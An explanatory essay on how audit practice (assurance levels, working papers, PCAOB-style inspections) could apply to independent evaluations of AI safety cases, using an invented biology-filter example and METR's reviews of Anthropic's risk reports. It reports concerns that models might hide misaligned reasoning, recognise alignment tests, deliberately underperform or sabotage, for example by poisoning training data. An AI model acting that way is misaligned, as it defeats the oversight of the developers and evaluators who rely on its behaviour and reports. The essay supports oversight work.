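| Requests in Korean often succeed; no others do | Qualified | "In our opinion, except for requests in Korean, which often succeeded, the safeguards let through fewer than 1 in 1,000." | "Except for requests in Korean, which often succeeded, nothing came to our attention ..." |
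| The evaluator could not test Korean | Qualified | "In our opinion, except for the possible effect of requests in Korean, which we could not test, ..." | "Except for the possible effect of requests in Korean, which we could not test, nothing came to our attention ..." |
| 17 confirmed failures across many topics | Adverse | "In our opinion, the safeguards do not meet the claimed limit." | "Our work showed that the safeguards do not meet the claimed limit." |
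| The developer ends access after 500 trials | Disclaimer | "We could not obtain enough evidence and express no conclusion." | The same |

The two levels of assurance differ most in their unqualified conclusions, where the negative wording used for limited assurance can mislead. If an evaluator giving limited assurance ran 600 trials with the same grader and saw no failures, it could rule out only failure rates above about 5.5 in 1,000, more than five times the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000. Its conclusion would still mention the claimed limit, so the evaluator should print the rate it could rule out next to that figure.

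The Korean exception also matters, even if it covers only a tiny share of the sampled requests, because attackers choose their own language and can use a translation program. A qualified conclusion may be right for the claim about the failure rate, but the same finding probably calls for an adverse conclusion on the developer's larger claim that releasing the model gives no serious help to anyone making a biological weapon.

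### What the conclusion has to state

None of these wordings is complete, because a reader could apply them to another model or to the whole safety case. A usable version for the clean run might be:

> We examined one claim in version 3 of the safety case, that the safeguards let through fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful biology requests. We tested model 2.1 with filter 7 between 2 and 20 March. In our opinion, with reasonable assurance, the claim is true for the kinds of request in our sampling plan. We did not examine the claims about monitoring or about access without the filter, and we express no conclusion on the safety case as a whole. We relied on the developer's statement that customers will receive the same model and filter. This conclusion lapses on 20 September, or earlier if the developer changes the model or filter or if anyone demonstrates a reliable way past the filter.

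The evaluator names both the model and the version of the safety case, because developers revise their arguments during a review. METR wrote separate reviews of two versions of one Anthropic report, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. METR (2026) also promised to update its review if the public version changed enough to affect its opinions.

The sentence about reliance separates what the evaluator checked from what the developer told it. If the developer's statement about the filter turns out to be false, readers will know which part of the conclusion fails. Scope limitations belong next to the opinion because people quote the opinion but seldom the appendix.

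The evaluator should name observable events that would end the conclusion's validity, because an AI developer can retrain a filter the day after the evaluator signs. Financial auditors have less need of such an expiry clause because they report on a year that has ended, and its figures rarely change. If the clause named only "a significant change in risk", the developer would be left to decide whether one had happened.

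Some of these events lie outside the tested system. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed the claims that must stay true for its assessment to cover later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) proposed adding the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale in a way that gives the model better opportunities for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. A new customer could therefore make the assessment lapse even if the model stayed the same. A final date is still useful for events that nobody thought to list. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic plans a new risk report every three to six months, which would give a natural date. A conclusion that lapses may have been correct when the evaluator signed it, unlike one that the evaluator has to withdraw.

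### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has written the longest public series of such conclusions. Some time after adopting its present name in December 2023, however, it wrote that people should not consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and it described its early work on those models as informal pilots or research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered all of that work, METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to inform a decision to deploy.

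The first review in the series covers *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They divided the risk into nine pathways, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and relied on three general claims: the models were unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning on complex tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

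METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed two months of exchanges. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and sample data from earlier alignment tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in evaluations. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, so accepting the first answer would have made monitoring of that reasoning look more reliable than the evidence justified.

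Other answers were harder to check. METR arranged private interviews to compare the checklist with what employees believed, but interviewed only one employee, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with Anthropic's answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power that went into the newer models. These estimates mattered to the argument that the models resembled their predecessors.

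METR agreed that the risk was low, but its public review raised three significant issues. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals "instinctually", without writing them down, and that the tests might not reveal this. It also thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out that the model recognised its alignment tests, and had not explained how complex an act of sabotage would need to be on some pathways. An earlier draft of the review raised six significant issues, and the number fell partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them.

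The pilot review also words its conclusion inconsistently. In its summary, METR agrees that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is "low", but later it agrees that the risk from *internal* use of both models is "very low". Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" for both internal and external use. The difference became more significant in August 2026, when Anthropic raised its own rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (ITmedia, *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, 2026). An evaluator should use the same wording each time it states its conclusion.

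In March 2026, METR received five passages that Anthropic had redacted from its public report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with another draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had two major disagreements. First, it thought the alignment tests, many of them artificial scenarios, were weaker evidence without a thorough study of whether the model recognised them as tests. Second, Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not expect to catch worrying new capabilities reliably.

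METR said it was "uncertain" about one of the four general claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. It also said it would have been less confident overall if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Few evaluators are so specific about what their confidence depends on. But the evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

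The May 2026 review was the harshest. It assessed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic again relied on a staff survey, and METR criticised its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR wrote that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR also published a review of a planned revision, but recommended the first review, which assessed the report as originally received.

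Two more reviews followed in the autumn, both of Anthropic's August 2026 report. The misalignment case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, the first of which is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation the report lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments and did not change its conclusions.

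In November, METR had much more information, with access to a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D. The newsletter thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up METR's position as questioning the risk report's methodology while affirming that risk is low.

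METR does not use the auditors' four labels, so the comparisons below are an interpretation. They separate the developer's conclusion about risk from the argument for it, because METR often judged the two differently. The table leaves out the lightweight review of October 2026.

| Review | On the level of risk | On the argument or a related claim |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot report | Unqualified | Qualified, over the model's ability to hide simple misaligned reasoning |
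| March 2026, Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Unqualified, partly on evidence from after release | Qualified, for lack of evidence that the model could not hide misaligned goals |
| May 2026, automated R&D | Unqualified, on evidence outside the report | Adverse, because the report did not support its conclusion |
| November 2026, automated R&D | Unqualified | Disclaimer on any claim that the models were below the warning threshold |

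The right label for METR's May conclusion depends on the claim being examined. If METR had been asked only whether the risk was very low, and had been limited to Anthropic's report, it would have lacked evidence and should have issued a disclaimer. If the claim is that the report establishes low risk, the conclusion is adverse, because METR found that the report did not establish this.

METR's role has changed since it wrote that it was not an auditor. It now publishes its conclusions, and in November it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. This right matters because in a companion report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR has also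 moved beyond reviewing companies' own arguments. Participants in its early 2026 assessment of several developers could not veto the public report, although METR warned that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". It wants the whole industry to adopt periodic assessments like this one.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that even with this access, "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their capacity keeping up with documents. Krell works for a vendor and offers no measurement, but a small team inside a large company should still name the areas it examined in its conclusion. Otherwise, readers may assume that it examined everything it was allowed to see.

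### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its argument

In May 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the argument for it. This was consistent, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. In the biology example, the developer might support its 1 in 1,000 claim with tests of last year's filter. The evaluator would reject those tests as irrelevant, but its own 3,400 trials of the current filter could still support the claim. Financial auditors do something similar when they replace a client's poor records with evidence they gathered themselves, since their opinion covers the accounts, however the bookkeeper arrived at the figures.

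Withholding agreement could also mislead people. If METR had published only its criticism, some readers would have inferred that Opus 4.6 might be able to automate whole fields of research, even though METR's own tests suggested otherwise. Someone deciding whether to restrict the model needs the evaluator's best judgement of the risk as well as its opinion of Anthropic's survey.

Readers may take "we agree that risk is low" as approval of the safety case. The summary in thezvi kept both halves of METR's position, but that newsletter's readers follow these reports closely. A developer's press release or a regulator's form might include only the agreement. The developer would then benefit from a sign-off without having repaired its argument, and could reuse that argument for its next model.

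The damage would appear in that next use. METR's additional evidence in May concerned Opus 4.6 after its release, so it could not have justified releasing the model, and it provides little evidence about a successor. In March, METR had already judged the changes in training and scale since Opus 4.5 too large for that model's good behaviour to provide strong assurance about 4.6. A sound argument could be tested again on a new model, whereas evidence from several uneventful weeks of public use can only be gathered after each new model is released, when the risk has already been taken.

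An evaluator's own grounds for a conclusion also need the same scrutiny as the developer's. If a company that used a model to automate a field would keep it secret, the absence of public reports is weak evidence that this hasn't happened. METR's own tests are stronger evidence, but an evaluator that relies on such tests should report them in enough detail for others to judge them, because otherwise it replaces one inadequate argument with another that nobody has reviewed.

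An evaluator may therefore agree with a developer's conclusion about risk while rejecting its argument, provided the evaluator gives separate conclusions on the safety case and on the risk. It should put the conclusion on the safety case first and state the grounds and level of assurance for its conclusion on the risk. The written agreement should forbid the developer to quote the conclusion on the risk without the one on the safety case. METR's May summary comes close, because it states both judgements in a single sentence and explains where the extra evidence came from. But where a rule makes permission to train or release a model depend on an adequate safety case, only the conclusion on the case should count, so METR's May review would have led to permission being refused under such a rule.

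## Keeping records that another expert can check

The evaluator's conclusion on the biology safeguard fits in one paragraph, but it depends on a grading program, 3,400 conversations with a model and several decisions about what to leave out. The evaluation file is the evaluator's record of what it planned, did, found and decided. If the file lacks detail, nobody can later tell whether the evaluator had good grounds for signing off on its conclusion or just happened to be right.

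### The experienced-auditor test

American auditors keep their files, called working papers, under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*. Each file must be detailed enough for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand from it alone what the auditors did, when and how extensively they did it, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The file must also show who did the work and who reviewed it, with dates for both.

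The imagined reader understands auditing and has studied the company's industry, so the file needn't explain the basics. But this reader didn't take part in the audit, so they can't fill gaps from memory. For the biology safeguard, the equivalent would be someone who has tested safeguards before and knows enough biology to recognise a dangerous answer.

The PCAOB took the idea of keeping records that another expert can check from the US General Accounting Office's standard for government audits. It also warned that a completed and initialled checklist needs proper documentation to support it. An AI evaluator who ticks "tested in Korean" would therefore also need records of those tests.

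Auditors must keep evidence that contradicts their conclusion and record how they dealt with it. A team member who disagrees with the final conclusion should document the disagreement. If the file is later found to have a gap, the auditor needs other persuasive evidence that the work was done. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but can't replace it.

The auditors must finish their procedures, evidence gathering and supervisory reviews before releasing the report. They then have at most 14 days to assemble the final file. The PCAOB shortened this limit from 45 days in changes set out in the Federal Register (2024). According to Bramwell's *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*, electronic files take less time to assemble, and a shorter period leaves less opportunity to alter them improperly. The largest firms had to comply first, and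 the limit now covers every registered firm for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, nobody may delete anything from an audit file once it closes. Auditors may add material if they record the date, who prepared it and the reason for adding it. They must keep the file for seven years after releasing the report, or longer if the law requires. If they abandon the engagement, the retention period runs from the day work stopped. The version of the standard that takes effect on 15 December 2026 leaves these rules unchanged.

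An AI evaluator could adopt the same deadline and retention period, but its records are harder to replace. An auditor who loses a bank's confirmation of a balance can usually ask the bank for another. A model may answer the same request differently the second time, or the developer may have retired it by then, so the transcript may be the only evidence of what happened. The agreement should also require the developer to keep the tested model and filter for as long as the evaluator keeps its file, so that an inspector can repeat some of the trials.

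### What the file should contain

The PCAOB wrote its rules for company accounts, so an evaluator has to work out the equivalents for safety cases. The table lists what an evaluator's file should contain and the gap each item would expose.

| Item | Gap it would expose |
|---|---|
| Plan and stopping rule, dated before the first trial | The evaluator continued until the results looked good, or redefined failure afterwards |
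| Model and safeguard versions for each day of testing | Part of the run tested a different system |
| All prompts, and the method of choosing them | The sample covers fewer topics than the conclusion implies |
| Full transcripts | The evaluator counted blank or incomplete answers as safe |
| Settings, such as the maximum length of an answer | The model had no room to give a harmful answer |
| The grader's instructions and error rates | The grader missed more failures than the calculation allowed for |
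| Pilot, failed and discarded runs, with reasons | The evaluator dropped a run because of its results |
| Access requests, refusals and delays | The conclusion omits a scope limitation |
| Contrary evidence and how the evaluator resolved it | Nobody explained a known failure |
| Drafts sent to the developer, its comments and the changes made | The developer talked the evaluator out of a finding |

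Transcripts take up the most space, so an evaluator might be tempted to keep only the scores. Suppose the server timed out on 150 of the 3,400 requests and the grading program marked the blank replies as safe. The evaluator would have only 3,250 real trials, fewer than the 3,328 needed for the claim to pass. A spreadsheet of scores would still show 3,400 safe results, but anyone who opened the transcripts would find the blanks.

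The PCAOB requires auditors to identify the items they examined, for example by recording that they started with invoice number 452 and took every 40th one after it. An evaluator can do the same by keeping the list of topics, skill levels and disguises it sampled from and the random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices). A reader can then draw the sample again and check whether any awkward requests were left out.

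Auditors also have to document more where they exercised more judgement. One line is enough to record which filter was running, but it is harder to judge whether an answer gave an attacker real help. For that judgement, the file should contain the grader's exact instructions, the expert-labelled answers used to measure its accuracy, and any cases on which the experts disagreed.

Changes between drafts need an explanation because a developer may have corrected a factual error or improperly pressed for softer wording. An appendix to METR's two published reviews of May 2026 describes the revision process, so readers can compare the versions. An evaluator that publishes only a final version should keep the same revision history in its file.

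### An index for the biology safeguard

The evaluator in this invented example released its sign-off on 27 March, so it had to close its file by 10 April. A one-page index of the file might look like this, with each reviewer's date before the release date.

| Ref. | Contents | Reviewed | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Agreement, level of assurance, declarations of interest | 12 Feb | Evaluator |
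| A2 | Plan: 3,400 trials, no failures allowed, 95% confidence | 20 Feb | Evaluator |
| A3 | Five access requests, all granted, one six days late | 23 Mar | Evaluator |
| B1 | Daily identifiers for model 2.1 and filter 7; settings | 23 Mar | Filter settings with developer, rest with evaluator |
| B2 | 3,400 prompts, sampling plan, random seed | 27 Feb | Evaluator, encrypted |
| B3 | 3,400 transcripts from the guarded model | 24 Mar | Evaluator, encrypted |
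| B4 | Answers to the same prompts without the safeguards | 24 Mar | Developer |
| C1 | Grader instructions; test on 800 known failures, 90% caught | 25 Mar | Evaluator, encrypted |
| C2 | Expert readings of 34 flagged and 100 unscored answers, none harmful | 25 Mar | Evaluator, encrypted |
| D1 | Pilot of 150 trials; discarded run of 200 | 23 Mar | Evaluator, encrypted |
| D2 | Three failures found by a contractor, and repeat tests | 25 Mar | Evaluator, encrypted |
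| E1 | Two drafts, the developer's comments, list of changes | 26 Mar | Evaluator |
| E2 | Summary of significant findings, calculation, signed conclusion | 27 Mar | Evaluator |

The entries under D deserve the closest reading. In late February the evaluator stopped a run after 200 trials, two of which had failed, because it noticed that the server was still using filter 6. Discarding the run was legitimate because the claim concerns filter 7, but a reader who sees the failures will want proof of the reason, which is in the server's version record for that day. The contractor's three failures also came from filter 6. The evaluator sent the same requests to filter 7, which blocked them all, and recorded the result separately because the requests were not a random sample.

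A reviewer can also use the index to check the number of conversations with the guarded model. The pilot, the discarded run, the main run and the three repeat tests add up to 3,753. The developer's server should show the same number for the evaluator's account. If it shows 4,253, the evaluator held 500 conversations that its file doesn't mention, and it may have left out a run that went badly.

Because of item B4, a complete file contains answers that could help attackers, a problem financial auditors rarely face. Without its safeguards, the model gave useful help on 2,040 of the 3,400 harmful requests. If the evaluator deleted those answers, nobody could check that the requests had really tested the safeguard. The evaluator should store them apart from the rest of the file and let very few people open them.

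Secrecy inside the evaluator's organisation can also make a file hard to follow. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename and makes a secret copy of its code for each evaluation. Only the researchers on an evaluation may see what the model wrote. These precautions protect developers, but an inspector reading the file years later would need a key to the codenames and the exact copy of the code. The evaluator should also authorise at least one reviewer from outside the team before the work begins, so that someone independent of the tests can check the transcripts before sign-off.

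### What a published report lets a reader check

Most people who rely on a sign-off will see only a published report. In August 2025 McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for describing evaluations in the reports that developers publish with their models. It starts with chemical and biological benchmarks and comes with a three-page template. Developers who follow it report, among other things, what a test measures and how that relates to the threat, which version of the model they tested, how they drew out its abilities and graded its answers, and how uncertain the results are.

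Readers can use these details to check the evaluator's work. If the biology evaluator reported that it found no failures in 3,400 trials and that its grader catches 90% of failures, anyone could calculate the upper bound of 0.98 failures per 1,000. A biologist could object that the topics omit an important route to a weapon. STREAM covers tests of what a model can do, so the evaluator would have to adapt it for tests of a safeguard, but the same kinds of detail are useful there.

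A reporting standard such as STREAM helps readers judge an evaluation as described, but they can't check that the trials took place or that the scores match the transcripts. They also wouldn't discover the 150 blank replies, or a discarded run that the evaluator chose not to mention. Publishing everything would create other problems, because the prompts could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass the test. An inspector can instead use the file to check whether the evaluator's description is true.

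Evaluators can show more clearly which material is public and which is not. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, who worked on it, listed what the public version left out: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He added that none of this affected the conclusions. In its updated May 2026 review of Anthropic's report, METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions. An inspector could use such a list to look up each item in the evaluator's file.

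### METR's redacted report on acceleration

Anthropic redacted the bulk of the most informative evidence from METR's November 2026 report on the acceleration of Anthropic's research, so METR included a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. The table was difficult to write because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what Anthropic wanted removed. By contrast, in its assessment of several developers earlier that year, METR could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

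The assessment lasted from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw measurements from several stages of training, test results for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts, and it interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It conceded that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces this concession in German.

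Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That would worsen the risk METR was investigating.

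His argument against publication is reasonable, but it is much weaker against letting a second expert, bound by the same confidentiality as METR, examine the evidence on site at Anthropic. The expert would add some risk of a leak, but competitors would not get a published explanation.

The case also shows how much can depend on a private document. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described a substantial speedup from AI but said its research was not yet going twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, and it added that exceeding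 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

A reader of the public sentence could easily have imagined a number much lower than 1.97, although the sentence was compatible with that figure and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. An inspector who wanted to judge METR's criticism would need both versions, exactly as METR received them. METR had also received redacted and unredacted drafts for its 2025 review. Keeping such pairs is the simplest way to record what a redaction removed.

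### Preserving evidence that the evaluator cannot take away

METR's six researchers at Anthropic work on company hardware, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, and other evaluators may work under similar arrangements. An AI developer that holds the evidence about its own safety case can delete it, change it or end the evaluator's access. *AS 1215* addresses part of this problem by requiring the office that signs an audit report to keep, or have access to, the records of any other office or firm that did some of the audit. That requirement covers records held by other auditors, not by the company being audited.

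The table compares four possible remedies.

| Remedy | What an inspector could do later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed copy, which the evaluator keeps encrypted | Read the evidence even if the developer has deleted its own copy | Whoever controls the key can refuse to open it |
| Cryptographic fingerprints | Confirm that the developer's files are the ones the evaluator used | A fingerprint cannot restore a missing file |
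| Inspection on site | Read the files in context and question staff | The files must still exist, and the developer controls the building |
| Custodian, an outside body that holds the evidence | Read the evidence without the developer's consent | A store of several developers' secrets would attract thieves |

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. With the widely used SHA-256 method, the code is 64 characters long, however large the file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. An evaluator who is not allowed to take 3,400 transcripts out of the building could therefore take their hashes instead. Years later, an inspector could recalculate all the hashes in seconds and compare them with the originals to find any transcript that had been altered. If only one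 had been altered, a random sample of 60 transcripts would have less than a 2% chance of including it.

Short files need an extra precaution. If a confidential file contains only a percentage with one decimal place, a competitor could calculate the fingerprints of all 1,001 possible values and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the file before taking the fingerprint prevents this.

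File fingerprinting is already sold for financial audits. Hanzo, an archiving vendor, recommends combining fingerprints with timestamps and storage that nobody can overwrite. A fingerprint shows only that a file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was taken. A transcript that was already false or incomplete will still match, so the evaluator should take fingerprints as the tests run and record every run, including those it abandons.

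Inspectors can review material on site that a developer would never release, but the company's presence can inhibit them. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Reuters reported that measures under discussion for outside evaluators included having company employees watch them work and barring them from working at two companies at once. If employees watched an inspector in the same way, the developer would learn which files had aroused suspicion. A ban on working at two companies would be even harder to apply to inspectors, who have to compare the work of evaluators across the industry.

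The evaluator can keep an encrypted copy of the secrets while a custodian keeps only the key, so a thief would have to steal from both to read them. The agreement should specify who may request the key and on what grounds, such as a missing file or a refusal to admit an inspector. The custodian would be of little use if the developer could veto each request.

These remedies work best together. For the biology safeguard, the evaluator would take fingerprints of the filter's settings and the unguarded answers on the day it used them. It would leave with an encrypted copy, and a custodian would hold the key. An inspector would normally read the originals at the developer's offices and check them against the fingerprints. The custodian would release the key only if a file was missing or didn't match, or if the developer kept the inspector out.

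The same arrangement could apply to the evidence on acceleration, perhaps with a set date for making it public. Commercial secrets about training lose value as competitors make the same discoveries, whereas instructions for a pathogen stay dangerous. A delay of two or three years might address much of McCandlish's concern, though the evidence would then be published too late to help anyone deciding in November 2026 how fast AI development should go.

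Checking METR's conclusion would require notes on METR's reasoning as well as Anthropic's data. METR's staff disagreed about what the evidence meant, and their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more. Under *AS 1215*, auditors would have to record such disagreements and significant changes in their assessment of risk. With only the data, an inspector could form a second opinion about the acceleration but could not tell how METR had reached its own.

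## Inspecting an evaluator's records for missing evidence

The evaluator of the biology safeguard released its sign-off on 27 March and closed its file on 10 April. Suppose an inspector opens the file that summer. The inspector only has to establish whether the evaluator had enough evidence, on the day it signed, to say that the safeguards let through fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, not whether that claim was true. Inspectors of financial audits have been asking the same question about auditors for two decades, and most of their procedure applies here.

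### How the PCAOB inspects an audit

Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 public companies. It inspects most smaller firms at least once every three years. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of 803 audits, according to *In the Arena*, a speech by one of its board members.

The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes how inspectors review a firm's audits. Inspectors choose which audits to review and which areas of each, and the firm cannot influence the choice. They usually pick recent audits and concentrate on areas that are complex, likely to contain a material error, or often deficient. For each area, they read the working papers and interview the people who did the work. If evidence seems to be missing, they discuss it with the firm and may look at more documents. If they still see a problem, they describe it in a comment form, and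 the firm may reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the matter in its report. The firm has 30 days to challenge a draft of the report, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

The most serious findings, unsupported sign-offs, go into Part I.A of the published report. An audit belongs there if the firm, "at the time it issued its audit report", had not obtained sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion. Part I.B covers other breaches of the standards, and Part I.C breaches of the independence rules. Criticism of the firm's quality control goes into Part II, which the PCAOB publishes only if the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months. In its report on Deloitte's 2025 inspection, the PCAOB (2026) put 3 of the 64 audits it reviewed in Part I.A, all because of problems in how the firm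 tested revenue or the controls over it.

A Part I.A finding doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts are wrong. Inspectors often can't tell whether they are, because they see the auditor's records and what the company has published but have no direct access to the company's management or books. The finding isn't a disciplinary ruling either, though inspectors may refer a case to the PCAOB's enforcement staff or to other authorities. An audit firm that does the missing work after the inspection may still appear in Part I.A, because it hadn't done that work when it signed the audit report.

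### Five checks on an evaluation file

An inspector of AI evaluators could keep the PCAOB's sequence of selection, reading, interviews, comments and replies. The reading itself needs a method suited to transcripts and test scores. Five checks would cover the likeliest gaps:

1. Trace each sentence of the conclusion back to the evidence for it.
2. Trace the raw runs forward to the conclusion and look for any that dropped out.
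3. Re-perform a sample of the work.
4. Compare the timestamps in the file with the date of the report.
5. Follow every challenge to the developer until it ends in an answer or in silence.

The table applies the first check to the biology sign-off, using the references in the evaluator's index.

| Statement in the sign-off | Where the inspector looks | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator tested model 2.1 with filter 7 between 2 and 20 March | B1, daily identifiers | The right model and filter on every day of testing |
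| The claim is true, with reasonable assurance | A2, B3, C1, C2 and E2: plan, transcripts, grader test, expert readings, calculation | 3,400 transcripts, no failures and correct arithmetic |
| The conclusion covers the kinds of request in the sampling plan | B2, prompts and plan | Requests on every topic and at every level of skill |
| The evaluator relied on the developer's statement about what customers will receive | E1, drafts and comments | A signed statement, sent with the comments on the second draft |

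An inspector who works backwards from an evaluator's conclusion opens only the documents the evaluator chose to cite. Every sentence in the report can pass this check, and the inspector will still never come across a run that the evaluator left out.

The second check therefore starts with the developer's server. Its log shows the same 3,753 conversations as the file, so no run is missing. The inspector assigns each conversation to the pilot, the discarded run, the main run or the repeat tests, and reads the stated reason for leaving out any that weren't counted. The server's version record confirms the evaluator's reason for discarding the run.

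Re-performance takes a minute for recalculating the upper bound, a few hours for running the grading program again on the stored transcripts, and days for having a second biologist read a sample. The inspector can also send some of the requests to the preserved model and filter again. A model's answers vary, so one changed answer doesn't prove that a transcript is false, and the inspector should compare rates instead. If experts found that 2 of 200 re-sent requests drew a harmful answer, that would be hard to reconcile with the claim, because at a true rate of 1 in 1,000, two or more failures in 200 independent requests would happen less than 2% of the time.

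For the fourth check, the inspector confirms that the evaluator dated its plan before the first trial and finished its reviews before 27 March, and that anything added after 10 April carries a date and a reason. The inspector also checks the intervals between timestamps, because a reviewer who approved 3,400 transcripts two minutes after opening them did not read them. People can change the clocks on their computers, so the inspector should compare the evaluator's timestamps with the developer's server and with any fingerprints the evaluator deposited outside its office.

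The last check needs the emails and drafts as well as the test data. The inspector lists every question the evaluator asked the developer, then looks for the answer, the evidence behind it and the evaluator's decision. These are all on record for the three failures that a contractor found. When a challenge is dropped, the evaluator might have emailed to ask whether the filter treats very long requests differently, and the developer might have promised to check, but the next draft no longer mentions the subject. Interviews can help, since someone on the team may remember why the question was dropped. METR's 2025 question to Anthropic about training pressure led to a revised report, so an inspector could mark it as resolved.

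### The repeated prompts

The biology file has passed the tracing checks, and the inspector has found nothing wrong with its dates or correspondence. The problem appears during re-performance, when the inspector uses the recorded random seed to redraw the sample of requests.

The two lists match for the first 2,000 requests and then differ. In the evaluator's file, request 2,001 is identical to request 1, request 2,002 to request 2, and so on to the end. A program that compares all the requests finds that 1,400 of the 3,400 repeat an earlier prompt. In an interview, a member of the team explains that she generated 2,000 requests before the plan was final. When the plan called for 3,400, she ran the generating program again for the other 1,400 and forgot to change the seed. The reviewer who approved the list on 27 February had checked its length and spread of topics, which were both correct.

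The inspector would probably have missed this by reading transcripts in the ordinary way. A random sample of 60 transcripts would have had only about a one in three chance of containing both copies of at least one request, and the inspector would still have had to notice the duplication.

Without the repeats, the evaluator has 2,000 clean trials. The upper bound at 95% confidence follows from the same formula as before:

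1 − 0.05^(1/2,000) ≈ 1.50 per 1,000

The grader catches 90% of failures, so the inspector divides by 0.9 and gets about 1.66 failures per 1,000 requests. The evaluator had calculated 0.98 and signed a claim that there were fewer than 1 per 1,000. A safeguard that failed exactly once in 1,000 requests would have passed this test about 17% of the time, but the evaluator had planned for no more than 5%.

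The inspector sends a comment form:

> The conclusion relies on 3,400 trials without a failure, but 1,400 of them repeat requests already counted. The 2,000 different requests in the file support an upper bound of about 1.66 failures per 1,000, which is above the limit in the claim. Please identify any other evidence, obtained by 27 March, that supports the conclusion.

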